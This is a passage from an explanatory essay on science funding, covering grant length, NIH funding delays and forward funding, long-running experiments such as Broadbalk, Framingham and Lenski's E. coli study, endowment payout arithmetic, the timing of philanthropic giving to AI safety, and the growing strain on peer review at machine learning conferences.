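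The length of the grant made little difference. Doubling it reduced the share of professors who chose speed by about 4 percentage points and had no clear effect on the average professor's interest in risk, but it raised tenured professors' interest in riskier projects by about 7 points more than it did for colleagues without tenure. Few funders would double the length of their grants, and Myers and Tham estimate that more realistic changes of 15% to 30% would shift choices by only 1 or 2 points.

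The difference between tenured and untenured professors fits Manso's model well. A tenured professor can survive a failed project, but a professor who faces a tenure decision in two years needs results by then, however long the grant lasts. Longer grants may therefore help young researchers least, though they are the group that the slow science movement most wants to protect from pressure to publish.

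The results on accuracy are a bigger problem for the idea that slower research is safer. Neither longer nor larger grants made professors significantly more likely to choose accuracy. Myers and Tham suggest that scientists underinvest in reliability mainly because it brings them too little reward, rather than because they lack resources. If they are right, a funder that wants more careful work has to pay for checking or reward it, since scientists who feel less hurried will not necessarily use the extra time to check their work.

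Each professor in the survey also compared a shorter grant with a longer one and said how large the longer grant would have to be for the two to be equally attractive. The shorter grants averaged $782,000 over 3.5 years. For an 8-year grant, professors would accept $607,000 on average.

Myers and Tham fitted these answers to a formula in which the value of a grant is proportional to A^γ × D^(1−γ), where A is the amount, D is the duration, and a higher γ means that money matters more relative to time. They estimated γ at roughly 0.8, which means professors valued a 1% increase in money nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in length. The professors would give up about $50,000 for an extra year ($57,000 in the full sample), or about 7% of an average grant.

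This is the best evidence against expecting much from longer grants, but most reformers want more than the kind of extension the survey tested. Professors in the survey received the whole sum at once, so an extra year gave them longer to spend it but no extra money. When HHMI moves from five years to seven at the same annual rate, the scientist gets 40% more money as well as two more years. The low value that professors put on a later expiry date does not show what that combination would be worth. The survey also did not specify how the funder would treat a failed project, so it could not test the part of Manso's argument about tolerating failure.

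Myers and Tham's survey asked about hypothetical funding, so it measures intentions. Only 3.3% of the people they contacted completed it, but those who did had similar grants and publications to those who did not, and a statistical correction for who chose to respond made little difference.

In 2015 NIGMS, NIH's institute for basic biomedical science, introduced awards that lasted about 30% longer than its usual grants but provided 10% to 20% less money. Some scientists welcomed the stability and the freedom to follow new directions, while others feared having to lay people off. Myers and Tham estimate that holding one of these awards rather than a usual grant would change a scientist's choice of research strategy by about 1 percentage point.

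They think such programmes matter more through the people they attract. Professors who were more risk-averse, or who found it harder to raise money elsewhere, valued longer grants more. A funder that offers longer, smaller grants to encourage daring research may therefore attract more cautious applicants.

### Gaps, delays and quick decisions

Longer grants may also help even if nobody takes more risks, because they need renewing less often. Each renewal can leave a laboratory without money for a time, even if the application succeeds. Tham, Staudt, Perlman and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, used tax and earnings records to follow the staff of laboratories that depended on a single NIH project grant. When funding stopped for more than 30 days, staff became 3 percentage points more likely not to be working in the United States, an increase of 40%. Those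 who still had American jobs earned 20% less than staff whose funding had continued. Trainees and other staff below faculty rank lost the most.

A laboratory can lose people it spent years training because of a funding gap of a few weeks. Longer grants would mean fewer renewals at which this could happen, but a funder could also prevent much of this loss by deciding on renewals sooner or by lending the laboratory money until the decision arrives.

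Recent delays at NIH have been longer than the threshold in that study. The agency ran about 44 days behind its usual pace of spending in fiscal year 2025 and 42 days behind through early July 2026, according to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026). Jennifer Troyer, a former NIH official, described an extra stage of political review that stopped awards she had already signed. The agency-wide average doesn't show how long any one laboratory went without funding. But HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026) reported that Joshua Gordon, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said people were losing their jobs because of uncertainty about whether grants would come through.

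Fast Grants showed how quickly a funder can decide. The economist Tyler Cowen, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started the programme in April 2020 for scientists working on COVID-19. They wanted scientists to be able to apply in under half an hour, hear back within 48 hours and receive the money within a week. About 4,000 applications arrived in the first week.

The founders later surveyed their recipients and published the results in Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021). About 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. Recipients gave these estimates to the people who had funded them, so the figures probably overstate the programme's effect. One grant supported SalivaDirect, a saliva test for the virus from Yale University. Yale had an endowment of more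 than $30 billion, but its School of Public Health had not provided money in time.

In the same survey, Azoulay and Greenblatt report, 78% of Fast Grants recipients said they would significantly change their research if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them, for example by pursuing more ambitious programmes or testing ideas that others expected to fail. Myers and Tham found small effects, but they asked professors to imagine more years or more dollars, not freedom from the funder's demands. Scientists may care less about how long a grant lasts than about what they must promise to get it.

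Government agencies can also decide quickly. According to IFP's *How the NSF Moved Faster Than the NIH*, federal science grants typically spend 9 to 12 months in review, but two National Science Foundation programmes usually provide money in less than a month. One funds urgent research, and the other funds early work on untested ideas. Congress allows both to skip outside peer review.

A funder can decide quickly and still give a long grant, for example by choosing a scientist in a month and supporting her for ten years. A hasty choice can waste more money when the grant is longer. This is a reason to review long awards more carefully, but not to leave applicants waiting.

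### What long commitments cost

Under NIH's usual system of annual instalments, most of each year's budget goes to grants from earlier years. In 2025 it moved to paying for many more grants in full at the start, which shows what longer commitments cost. R&D World's *What the NIH's new funding model means for your lab* explains that fully funded projects can continue through a government shutdown, and that paying upfront keeps the agency's future budgets free for new priorities.

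Switching to paying for grants in full at the start temporarily reduces the number a funder can award. Suppose a budget of 400 units a year supports 400 laboratories, each with a four-year grant that costs 1 unit a year. Every year, 100 grants end and 100 begin. If the funder starts to pay for new grants in full, it still owes 300 units on old grants in the first year, and the remaining 100 units buy only 25 new ones. It can afford 50 in the second year, 75 in the third, and 100 from the fourth year on. In total, it awards 150 fewer grants than it would have without the switch, and by the third year only 250 laboratories have one. The number of funded laboratories eventually recovers because the funder no longer owes anything on old grants.

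Jeremy Berg, a former director of NIGMS, projected the effect of NIH moving towards "50% forward funding", which apparently means spending half of the budget for new grants on grants that are paid in full at the start. R&D World reports that the number of grants would fall from about 10,000 to 6,200. It calls these active grants, but the figures make more sense as new awards in one year. If the budget covers the first year of 10,000 four-year grants, half of it would pay for the first year of 5,000 grants and the other half would pay for all four years of 1,250, for a total of 6,250.

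The number of NIH research project grants fell in the 2025 fiscal year and again in 2026, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). From October 2025 to 6 March 2026, NIH made 1,189 new and renewed awards, compared with 2,322 in the same period a year earlier and 2,546 the year before that, according to counts that Berg posted on social media and Fierce Biotech reported in *Despite boosted funding, NIH still slow to award grants* (2026).

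Paying in advance does not explain all of those early-2026 numbers. Berg blamed the screening of proposals against new political priorities, possible limits on NIH's access to its funds, and vacancies in its leadership. A government spokesman blamed the shutdown that began in October 2025. NIH had also lost thousands of staff.

Whole-year totals are better evidence, because NIH committed its entire budget in both 2025 and 2026. If all the money went out by September, delay alone could not have reduced the number of awards. The money must have gone into fewer, more expensive commitments, and paying for several years at once has that effect. An opinion article in The Scientist, *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (2026), likewise predicts that some of the administrative delays will pass and that advance payment will have a more lasting effect.

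NIH's change made payment earlier but did not lengthen the research. A scientist with a prepaid four-year grant still has to show results after four years, so she has about as much reason to explore as before. NIH has therefore accepted some of the drawbacks of patient funding without getting its main benefit, although it has protected projects from interruption.

Longer terms would also permanently reduce the number of grants available each year. If the imaginary funder gave seven-year grants instead of four-year ones at the same annual rate, it could still support 400 laboratories at a time, but only 57 grants would come free each year instead of 100. Grant holders would have more security, but other applicants would be less likely to get a grant. Newcomers would suffer most unless the funder reserved places for them. NIH announced in October 2026 that it had given a record number of grants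 to early-career investigators, so an agency can protect them even while its total falls, but more experienced applicants then get fewer grants.

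## How research is kept going across generations

Some questions take longer to answer than any grant lasts, and a few take longer than a career. A seven-year study can't show what a century of the same fertiliser does to a field, or whether blood pressure at forty predicts dementia at eighty. Such research needs cross-generational funding, which is money intended to outlast the people who start the work. The founders also have to pass on their specimens and records, the skill to continue the work in the same way, and a reason to continue an experiment someone else began. Three famous long experiments nearly ended because they ran short of one of these.

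### A wheat field, from 1843

John Bennet Lawes, an English landowner, patented a process for making superphosphate fertiliser in 1842 and used part of the profits to pay for experiments on his estate at Rothamsted, north of London. *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment, Rothamsted, UK*, by Poulton, Johnston and colleagues, describes the oldest of these experiments still running. Lawes and the chemist Joseph Henry Gilbert sowed Broadbalk field with wheat in autumn 1843. They left one long strip untreated, gave each of the others a different mixture of nutrients or manure, and grew wheat there again every year. They wanted to know how much grain ordinary land could yield, and for how long. They also wanted to win a dispute with Justus von Liebig, the chemist whom Stengers treats as the father of fast science. Liebig held that crops could get enough nitrogen from the air, and the dispute is one reason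 usually given for the experiment's long life.

Lawes sold his factories in 1872 and in 1889 put £100,000, about $20 million in today's money, into a trust to continue the work. The Rothamsted Experimental Station's report for 1934 shows that the trust brought in only a little over £2,000 a year. The government contributed nothing until 1910.

The experiment first ran short of labour, because large groups of men had kept the weeds down by hoeing and many of them did not return from the First World War. By the 1920s weeds had cut yields on every strip, and the station saved the experiment only by leaving sections of the field unsown in turn. Then the land came up for sale. The trust had the use of the fields, but the Lawes family owned the estate, and building was getting nearer. Negotiations began in May 1931 and ended with a purchase in May 1934, according to a newspaper account in the archive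 Papers Past. The trustees had to ask the public for the £30,000 price, and The Spectator (1934) warned of "a national, an imperial disaster" if they failed.

In the 1960s, scientists questioned whether Victorian wheat grown in a Victorian way could teach modern farmers anything, and government money depended on the answer. In 1968 the station switched to a modern short-strawed variety, which doubled yields, and began rotating wheat with other crops on part of the field. It kept growing wheat continuously on the rest to preserve the old comparison. Today the Lawes trust shares the cost with a British research council. Rothamsted Research lists the council's grants in terms of about five years each, so the world's oldest field experiment is funded on much the same schedule as an ordinary project.

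The experiment has run long enough to show that farmers can maintain or raise wheat yields for nearly two centuries with either manure or inorganic fertiliser, provided that they control acidity, weeds and disease (Seed Today, *Review of world’s longest running field experiment underscores its continuing value*, 2024). The station has also stored jars of grain, straw and soil since the 1840s, and these brought a less predictable benefit. In *Wheat archive links long-term fungal pathogen population changes to air pollution* (2005), Sarah Bearchell and colleagues tested the stored wheat for the DNA of two fungi that attack its leaves, and found that the balance between the two had followed Britain's sulphur dioxide emissions since 1844. Lawes could not have planned that study, because DNA was unknown when the station began storing samples.

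Successors also inherit the founders' mistakes. Lawes and Gilbert did not repeat their treatments on several strips or assign them at random, which still limits statistical analysis of the results. In 1919 the station hired a young mathematician, Ronald Fisher, to analyze its accumulated records, and he went on to develop much of the modern theory of experimental design there.

### A town, from 1948

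Heart disease was the leading cause of death in the United States by the 1940s, and doctors did not know why some people got it. In 1948 Congress provided $500,000 to start a study in Framingham, Massachusetts, according to NIH's *The Framingham Heart Study* (2025). Researchers recruited 5,209 residents aged 28 to 62 and examined them regularly. They linked heart disease to smoking in 1959 and to high blood pressure and cholesterol in 1961, and they popularized the term "risk factor".

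That success nearly ended the study. An official committee concluded that Framingham had adequately tested its main hypotheses and recommended ending the clinical examinations, and the study was due to close in June 1970. Accounts of the rescue differ. Vanderbilt University's medical centre (VUMC, 2013) credits President Nixon, who provided a federal contract in 1971 after researchers had sought private money. UCSF's *Tobacco industry funding delayed data on heart study* (2010) focuses on one source of that private money, the Council for Tobacco Research. The cigarette companies behind it wanted control of the data and hoped to blame heart disease on age or ethnicity, but a study months from closing could not be selective about its funders. The link with smoking had already been published, so the companies could not suppress it, but UCSF's researchers found that the companies' published criticisms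 confused the question for several years.

Closing the Framingham study in 1970 would have done little harm to work on the committee's hypotheses, but it would have left the study unable to answer questions that nobody had yet asked. The study began enrolling the participants' children in 1971 and their grandchildren in 2002, which later allowed geneticists to trace risks through families. From the late 1980s, as the first recruits grew old, researchers could compare dementia with blood pressure readings taken decades earlier. A new study would have needed at least as long as Framingham to produce those readings. Donald Lloyd-Jones, who became the study's sixth principal investigator in 2025, told The Brink in *Exercise, Eat Well, Don’t Smoke* that it is now in many ways a study of ageing.

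Each generation of researchers also inherits the participants' goodwill. When federal budget cuts took $4 million from the study in 2013, Boston University's *Framingham Heart Study Carries on, Despite Budget Cuts* reported that one of the study's leaders feared losing people who had come back for decades because they knew the investigators. The study later received more money, including $31.5 million in July 2026 to renew its research on brain ageing, but money alone cannot replace participants who have stopped coming.

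### Twelve flasks, from 1988

In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put genetically almost identical *E. coli* bacteria into twelve flasks of weak sugar solution. He wanted to see whether evolution repeats itself. Every day since, apart from a few pauses, someone has moved 1% of each culture into fresh solution, where it regrows a hundredfold, or about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample of the bacteria, so that it can later revive them and compare them with their descendants. Lenski planned to consider the experiment long-term once it reached 2,000 generations, which would take less than a year.

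Lenski's first application for funding failed, he told the ecologist Jeremy Fox in *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015). But he had just won an NSF award for young investigators that let him choose his own research. Later he relied on a series of NSF grants, the most recent very small, and on discretionary money from an endowed professorship at Michigan State University.

The experiment came closest to ending because its founder, Lenski, was bored. Around 2000 the bacteria seemed to have almost stopped changing, and he had become fascinated by computer programs that evolve much faster. He told NSF that the experiment felt "almost like a yoke around my neck". During a sabbatical in France he thought of phoning the laboratory to shut it down, according to Quanta Magazine's *A Conductor of Evolution’s Subtle Symphony* (2016). His wife and colleagues talked him out of it.

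In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, one flask turned cloudy. Its bacteria had evolved the ability to eat citrate, which had been in the solution from the start but which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. None of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability after 75,000 generations. Zachary Blount, then Lenski's student, restarted thousands of populations from frozen ancestors to test whether the change could have happened at any time or depended on earlier mutations. A three-year grant would have covered roughly the first 7,000 generations, and even a ten-year grant would have ended five years before the flask turned cloudy. The bacteria have also continued to improve, with no limit in sight, despite an apparent standstill.

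In 2022, while he could still help with the succession, Lenski passed the experiment to Jeffrey Barrick at the University of Texas, a former postdoctoral researcher in his laboratory. Lenski reports in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* that Barrick's team checked the frozen samples against the list and found one error, a single wrong digit. He now thinks each label should state the population and generation instead of a serial number that only his own laboratory can interpret. In 2025 Barrick moved to Michigan State and took the bacteria back with him (Michigan State University, *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU*, 2025). *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) dates the restart to 10 September, at 82,000 generations.

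Much of the skill belongs to people who are seldom mentioned in accounts of the discoveries. Barrick counted more than 12,000 daily transfers in the laboratory's notebooks. Neerja Hajela, Lenski's laboratory manager, did 4,349 of them. The person in charge of the flasks in Texas trained his replacement before he left in 2024.

A young scientist who takes over a long-running experiment risks looking unoriginal, which can keep her from getting tenure. Lenski's solution is to choose successors who have already earned tenure with their own work but are young enough to run the experiment for about 25 years, and to give them money so that it is not a burden. He has been asking for an endowment since at least 2013.

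### Why short grants sufficed, and when they don't

None of these experiments relied on an endowment alone. Each survived through repeated short commitments and, at the worst moments, because individuals refused to let it stop. But these examples include only experiments that survived. Lawes and Gilbert began another large trial, on root crops in Barnfield, a few months before Broadbalk, and the field has been under grass since the 1970s. No one knows what an experiment that closed after fifteen years would have shown in its sixteenth, so the famous cases may make persistence look wiser than it is on average.

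Funders have a fair reason to hesitate over long-running research. *Getting better with age*, a paper on a long-running experiment in Kenya that fences grazing animals out of plots, acknowledges the problem and offers no way around it: "funders cannot support research simply on faith that valuable findings will eventually happen". The Kenyan team therefore wrote its proposals around short-term questions and ran each new study on the old plots. This approach fails when fashions change and reviewers lose interest in the new questions, or when a budget is cut.

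A cheap remedy is to guarantee funding only for an experiment's daily care. If that care costs $100,000 a year, an endowment of $2.5 million that pays out 4% a year will cover it, and scientists can compete for ordinary grants to do anything more ambitious. This keeps the experiment available for new questions later, while grant reviewers still judge whether each question is worth asking.

### How long an endowment lasts

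An endowment keeps its value if it earns at least as much, after inflation, as it pays out. Suppose a donor gives $100 million and the investments earn 5% a year above inflation. The table shows what happens at three rates of payout, in millions of dollars at constant prices.

| Yearly payout | Fund after 30 years | First year's payout | Payout after 30 years | Total paid over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
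| 4% | 135 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 139 |
| 5% | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 150 |
| 7% | 55 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 159 |

If the fund pays out 4% a year, it grows by 1% a year and reaches about 1.35 times its original size after thirty years. If it pays out 7%, it shrinks by 2% a year, to about 0.55 times its original size. Over the thirty years, the higher rate gives away only $20 million more and leaves the fund with $80 million less. From about the nineteenth year on, the annual payments are also smaller than they would be at 4%.

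Actual investments do not earn a steady 5%. If the cautious fund pays a fixed $4 million a year, it needs at least $80 million to sustain the payments. A crash that cuts it from $100 million to $70 million leaves it below that level, and thirty more years of 5% returns and $4 million payments would reduce it to $37 million. Research costs can also rise faster than other prices. If they rise 2% a year above inflation, the 4% fund's growing payout buys about a quarter less research after thirty years than at the start.

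A donor who doesn't need a fund to last forever can spend much more each year. A $100 million fund earning 5% can pay out $8 million a year for twenty years before it runs out.

### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin set up the longest well-documented test of this arithmetic. In a 1789 codicil to his will, he left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each to lend at 5% to married craftsmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 in a hundred years, since 1.05^100 is about 131. Each city was then to spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for a second century, which he expected to turn it into £4,061,000.

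Both funds survived but grew less than Franklin had projected. Boston's was worth about $391,000 after the first century, roughly two-thirds of his figure, though it had still grown about 4.6% a year. Philadelphia lost money on borrowers who did not repay, and its fund grew much less. When the trusts ended in 1990, Boston had about $5 million and Philadelphia a little over $2 million. Franklin's projection was around $18 million at the exchange rate of his day. His codicil also did not allow for inflation, and prices had risen more than tenfold by then.

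The purpose of Franklin's gift became obsolete long before the money was spent. As factories replaced apprenticeships during the nineteenth century, few young men met his conditions, and Boston put most of its fund into an insurance company's investments. Franklin's descendants sued for Philadelphia's share around 1890 and lost. Boston eventually used its money for a technical college, and Philadelphia's share went partly to scholarships for trades. Franklin would probably have approved of these uses, which kept to the spirit of his gift, but other people chose them. A founder who endows a narrow research question also risks having it become obsolete and leaving others to decide how to use the money. Broadbalk lasted partly because Rothamsted's scientists were free to change it.

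### A state fund, a ten-year award and a closing date

Japan has built the largest recent fund of this kind. Its government set aside 10 trillion yen, roughly $65 billion, to support a few universities out of investment returns, and a public agency began investing the money in 2022. The agency aims to earn 3% a year above inflation and may pay out up to 300 billion yen a year, or 3% of the original sum, so the fund could last indefinitely if it meets that target. In 2024, Tohoku University became the first to qualify for support, which can last up to 25 years.

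Unlike an ordinary endowment, the fund gets most of its capital from a government loan, which the agency must repay. A long run of bad returns would therefore threaten the principal as well as the payments. The universities must also plan to expand their activities by about 3% a year, so scientists there may be more aware of growth targets than of the fund's long horizon.

The Danish National Research Foundation, which Denmark's parliament created with an endowment in 1991, commits long-term funding to research groups. It funds a centre of excellence for six years, then for four more if an evaluation goes well, and then stops permanently. Ten years is long enough to train two successive groups of doctoral students on one problem, but it is much shorter than a generation, and the six-year review still puts some of the pressure of a renewal on the group.

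In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that his foundation would spend all its money and close at the end of 2045, instead of some decades after his death as previously planned. He expects it to give away more than $200 billion by then, about twice what it gave in its first 25 years. Gates argued that too many urgent problems could use the money now, and that later generations would have rich donors of their own. A closing date suits work such as eradicating polio, which can be finished and saves more lives the sooner that happens, but it would not suit a wheat field experiment meant to continue indefinitely.

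### The case for giving later

The economist Philip Trammell has made the most careful case for waiting, in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (2021), and other work on patient philanthropy. It starts from the fact that most people prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later. In the standard economic model of saving, that preference helps to set the interest rate:

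r = δ + ηg

Here r is the return on investment, δ is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later, g is the rate at which they get richer, and η measures how fast extra money loses value to them as they get richer. A donor who invests earns r, but the people she eventually helps will be richer, so a dollar will do less for them, and this loss runs at ηg a year. The good her dollar can do therefore grows at r − ηg, which equals δ. If δ is 2%, a dollar invested now does about 7.4 times as much good after a century. A donor who cares equally about people whenever they live should be willing to wait, because she doesn't discount that gain away as a typical investor does.

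Trammell adds that if impatient donors will pay for today's needs anyway, a patient donor who spends today partly replaces their money. In the simplest versions of his model, patient donors spend nothing early on and impatient donors spend nothing later.

The main objections to waiting are that the fund may be seized, or that its trustees may spend it on something the founder would have thought worthless. If the chance of losing the fund in one of these ways is h each year, the value of waiting grows at only δ − h. With δ at 2%, a 1% yearly risk cuts the gain over a century from 7.4 times to 2.7 times, a 2% risk removes it, and a 3% risk makes waiting a clear mistake. Whether to wait therefore depends on small differences in h, which nobody can measure well.

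Governments can seize or tax endowments, and endowments can drift from their founders' intentions. In the 1540s the English crown took over the chantries, endowments that paid priests to say masses for the dead, after the official religion had turned against the practice. In 2025 the US Congress raised the top tax rate on the investment income of university endowments from 1.4% to 8%. Henry Ford II left the board of the Ford Foundation in 1976, complaining that little in its work reflected the capitalism that had paid for it.

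The benefits of giving can also compound. The campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980 has saved lives every year since, and a researcher trained today will train others. Waiting is better only if the invested money grows faster than the benefits of the best gift available now. This is more likely when the gift would meet an ongoing need than when it could end a problem or start a new field. Trammell's argument gives donors a reason to consider waiting seriously, but whether waiting is better depends on the cause.

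### When to give to AI safety

Some very rich people now face this choice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026, and each of its seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). Staff at several AI companies have also become wealthy, and many of them care about AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm.

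The strongest reason to spend soon is that the money may become useless if donors wait. Research that arrives after people have deployed a dangerous system cannot prevent the damage. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10% chance each year that it becomes too late for her money to help, and that her investments earn 5%. A dollar held for a year is then worth an expected 94.5 cents of useful giving (0.9 × 1.05), and after five years about 75 cents. A century of compound growth is irrelevant to her, because the chance that the money can still help after even thirty years is about 4%.

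The donor should still wait if a dollar will buy much more safety research next year. In this example, waiting breaks even if research becomes only about 6% more productive per dollar each year. AI systems already do a growing share of research work, and if they doubled what a dollar could buy in a year, a dollar held back would be worth about $1.89. She would then do best to save until capable AI systems can do most of the work and the limit is how much compute she can pay for. This plan depends on those systems being trustworthy enough to do safety research, which is partly what the research is meant to establish.

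Cheaper AI labour also does little to speed up work whose pace depends on people. A new research group needs years to recruit and train its members, and a regulator or an outside evaluator needs years to earn trust. Donors cannot shorten this process by spending more later, so they should fund this work first.

However, a field can waste money that arrives too quickly. If only a few dozen people can lead a good project, ten times the budget will mostly pay for weaker projects or higher salaries. It may also draw the best researchers into judging applications, which is how Szilard's story "The Mark Gable Foundation" proposes to slow science. Donors new to the subject also need time to learn which research works. These are good reasons to increase spending over two or three years, but not to set up a permanent endowment.

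Shares in AI companies will probably be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety research will be most urgent, so keeping them gives a donor a kind of insurance. But one company's shares can collapse for reasons unrelated to AI's dangers. Keeping them also gives the donor a financial stake in the company's success, which may make her reluctant to pay for research that would embarrass it or campaigns that would slow it down.

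The tobacco companies' support for Framingham is a warning, though an imperfect one, since those companies set out to mislead and many AI donors sincerely want to reduce the danger. Safety researchers who depend on a single donor would still find it hard to publish bad news about that donor's company. Donors can reduce this problem by giving the money early to trustees who own no shares in the industry and are free to fund its critics.

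It makes sense for most such donors to spend heavily on people and institutions in the next few years, and to keep a reserve for research that AI systems may soon make cheaper. The reserve needs a closing date, like the Gates Foundation's date of 2045 but much sooner. Without one, trustees can always find a reason to wait another year. The donor should also write down in advance what would justify spending the reserve earlier, such as an AI system that can carry out a safety experiment from start to finish or clear evidence that a new model is dangerous.

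## Fast publication in machine learning

Much of the safety research that AI donors fund is in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. The field publishes faster than almost any other. Researchers rarely wait for a journal and instead post preprints, usually on arXiv, which others can build on the same week. Conferences review the papers later, and publishing at a leading conference helps a researcher's career as much as publishing in a good journal does in biology.

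### Deadlines and resubmission

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three largest general conferences, each have one submission deadline a year, spaced so that an author can try all three within twelve months. In 2025, NeurIPS announced its decisions on 18 September, six days before ICLR's full-paper deadline, so an author could resubmit a rejected paper to ICLR almost unchanged.

Machine learning researchers have little reason to delay publication. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* that AI results now often go out of date in less than seven months, about the time between NeurIPS's May deadline and its December meeting. Some work is outdated before its authors present it, and a paper that one conference rejects may no longer be new enough for the next. Chen, Duan and colleagues also count more than 4.5 papers a year per AI professor, about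 twice as many as a decade ago. Professors write most of these papers with students, so the figure measures the pressure on a whole laboratory.

### What growth does to reviewing

Submissions to NeurIPS have more than tripled since 2020. The figures for 2020 and 2025 come from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, and the 2024 figure comes from the Japanese research centre RIKEN AIP (2024). *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) gives the other two and credits the 2026 figure to RIKEN AIP.

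| Year | Submissions to NeurIPS |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 |
| 2021 | 9,122 |
| 2024 | 15,671 |
| 2025 | 21,575 |
| 2026 | 30,709 |

The other conferences have also grown. ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions from 76,159 authors, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). ICLR submissions rose from about 490 in 2017 to 19,525 in 2026. Arbuzov and colleagues report that the number may pass 60,000 for 2027.

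About three reviewers read each paper in full. At two hours a review, reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 took some 184,000 hours, or 92 years of one researcher's work. About three-quarters of that time went to papers that the conference rejected. The reviewers are researchers, so reviewing takes time away from their own research.

To have enough people to review papers in 2025, NeurIPS recruited 20,518 reviewers and relied on many first-time area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend a decision. Its organisers admit that less experienced reviewers make the process noisier. The fixed meeting date also limits how carefully anyone can check papers. Some authors wanted to answer objections that area chairs raised late, but the organisers could not allow this fairly without adding weeks to the schedule.

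It is less clear that growth has made the decisions worse. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two independent committees judge the same sample of papers. Both times, the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. In 2021 each committee picked between 25 and 29 papers for special attention, and they agreed on three. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) points out that the committees disagreed about as often in 2021 as in 2014, although submissions had grown more than fivefold. Decisions on papers near the borderline were therefore already close to random in 2014, and growth up to 2021 mainly increased the work of reviewing. Submissions have more than tripled since 2021, but NeurIPS has not repeated the experiment.

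Resubmission increases the effect of noise in reviewing. In a model that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to the two experiments, a paper from the bottom half has a 5% chance of acceptance at each attempt. If other conferences judge papers in the same way, submitting to three of them raises the chance to as much as 14% (1 − 0.95³). Good papers also get in eventually, but each attempt takes another six hours of reviewers' time.

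### Invented citations and machine-written papers

Some authors now submit text that neither they nor the reviewers have checked. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. It found at least 100 invented citations across 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. One paper listed its sources' authors as John Doe and Jane Smith.

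About 1% of the papers were affected, and an invented citation does not prove that a result is wrong. GPTZero was also promoting a new citation-checking product. But an invented source is among the easiest errors to find, and at least three reviewers had read each of these papers. The reviewers probably checked the experiments no more thoroughly, since that takes far longer.

ICLR (2026) checked papers for invented references before accepting them. Its software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore examined each flagged paper, and the organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference.

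The evidence on AI-written text is harder to interpret. NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view. In 2026 the track allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The organisers then ran a detector called Pangram, which divides a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and flags those that probably contain AI-written text. NeurIPS reported in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* that Pangram flagged every passage in 273 of 969 submissions, or 28.2%. The share a year earlier was 8.2%.

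A flagged passage can still contain sentences that a person wrote, so 28.2% is not the share of papers written entirely by AI. When the organisers used passages of about 100 words, the detector flagged every passage in only 2.2% of submissions. But it also misses more AI text when passages are shorter, and at that length none of ten test papers written entirely by ChatGPT had every passage flagged. False alarms seem rare, since none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT existed, had even half of its passages flagged. The figures show that many authors used AI heavily throughout their papers, but not how many had it write the entire paper.

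The organisers rejected 178 submissions and asked for documentation of how another 123 were written. They accept that careful use of AI can help research, but object that authors who submit unchecked text save themselves time and make more work for reviewers. Position papers may be an extreme case, because argument is easier to generate than data. In the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, the detector flagged every passage in 2.1% of a sample of 2026 submissions.

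### Whether more papers bring more progress

In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2025) describe a "production-progress paradox": the number of papers has grown enormously while, by several measures, scientific progress has stayed flat or slowed. One explanation is that writing papers was never the main constraint, because other scientists still have to read a result, test it and change their minds, and they can't do this any faster than before. Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI tools that speed up writing to extra lanes on a road to a toll booth, which bring more cars to the booth without getting more of them through.

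They also expect AI to add errors. In 2023 they had surveyed a mistake called leakage, in which information from the test data reaches a model during training and makes it look more accurate than it is. They found that it affected 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. Researchers who do not understand their tools can make this mistake in good faith, and easier tools will attract more such researchers.

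*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Johan Chu and James Evans, 2021) provides the best evidence that a field can become too large. Chu and Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers each year, a larger share of its citations went to papers that were already famous, and the list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. New papers also became less likely to displace older work. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers fall back on papers they know everyone else has read, so a new idea can't build up attention gradually.

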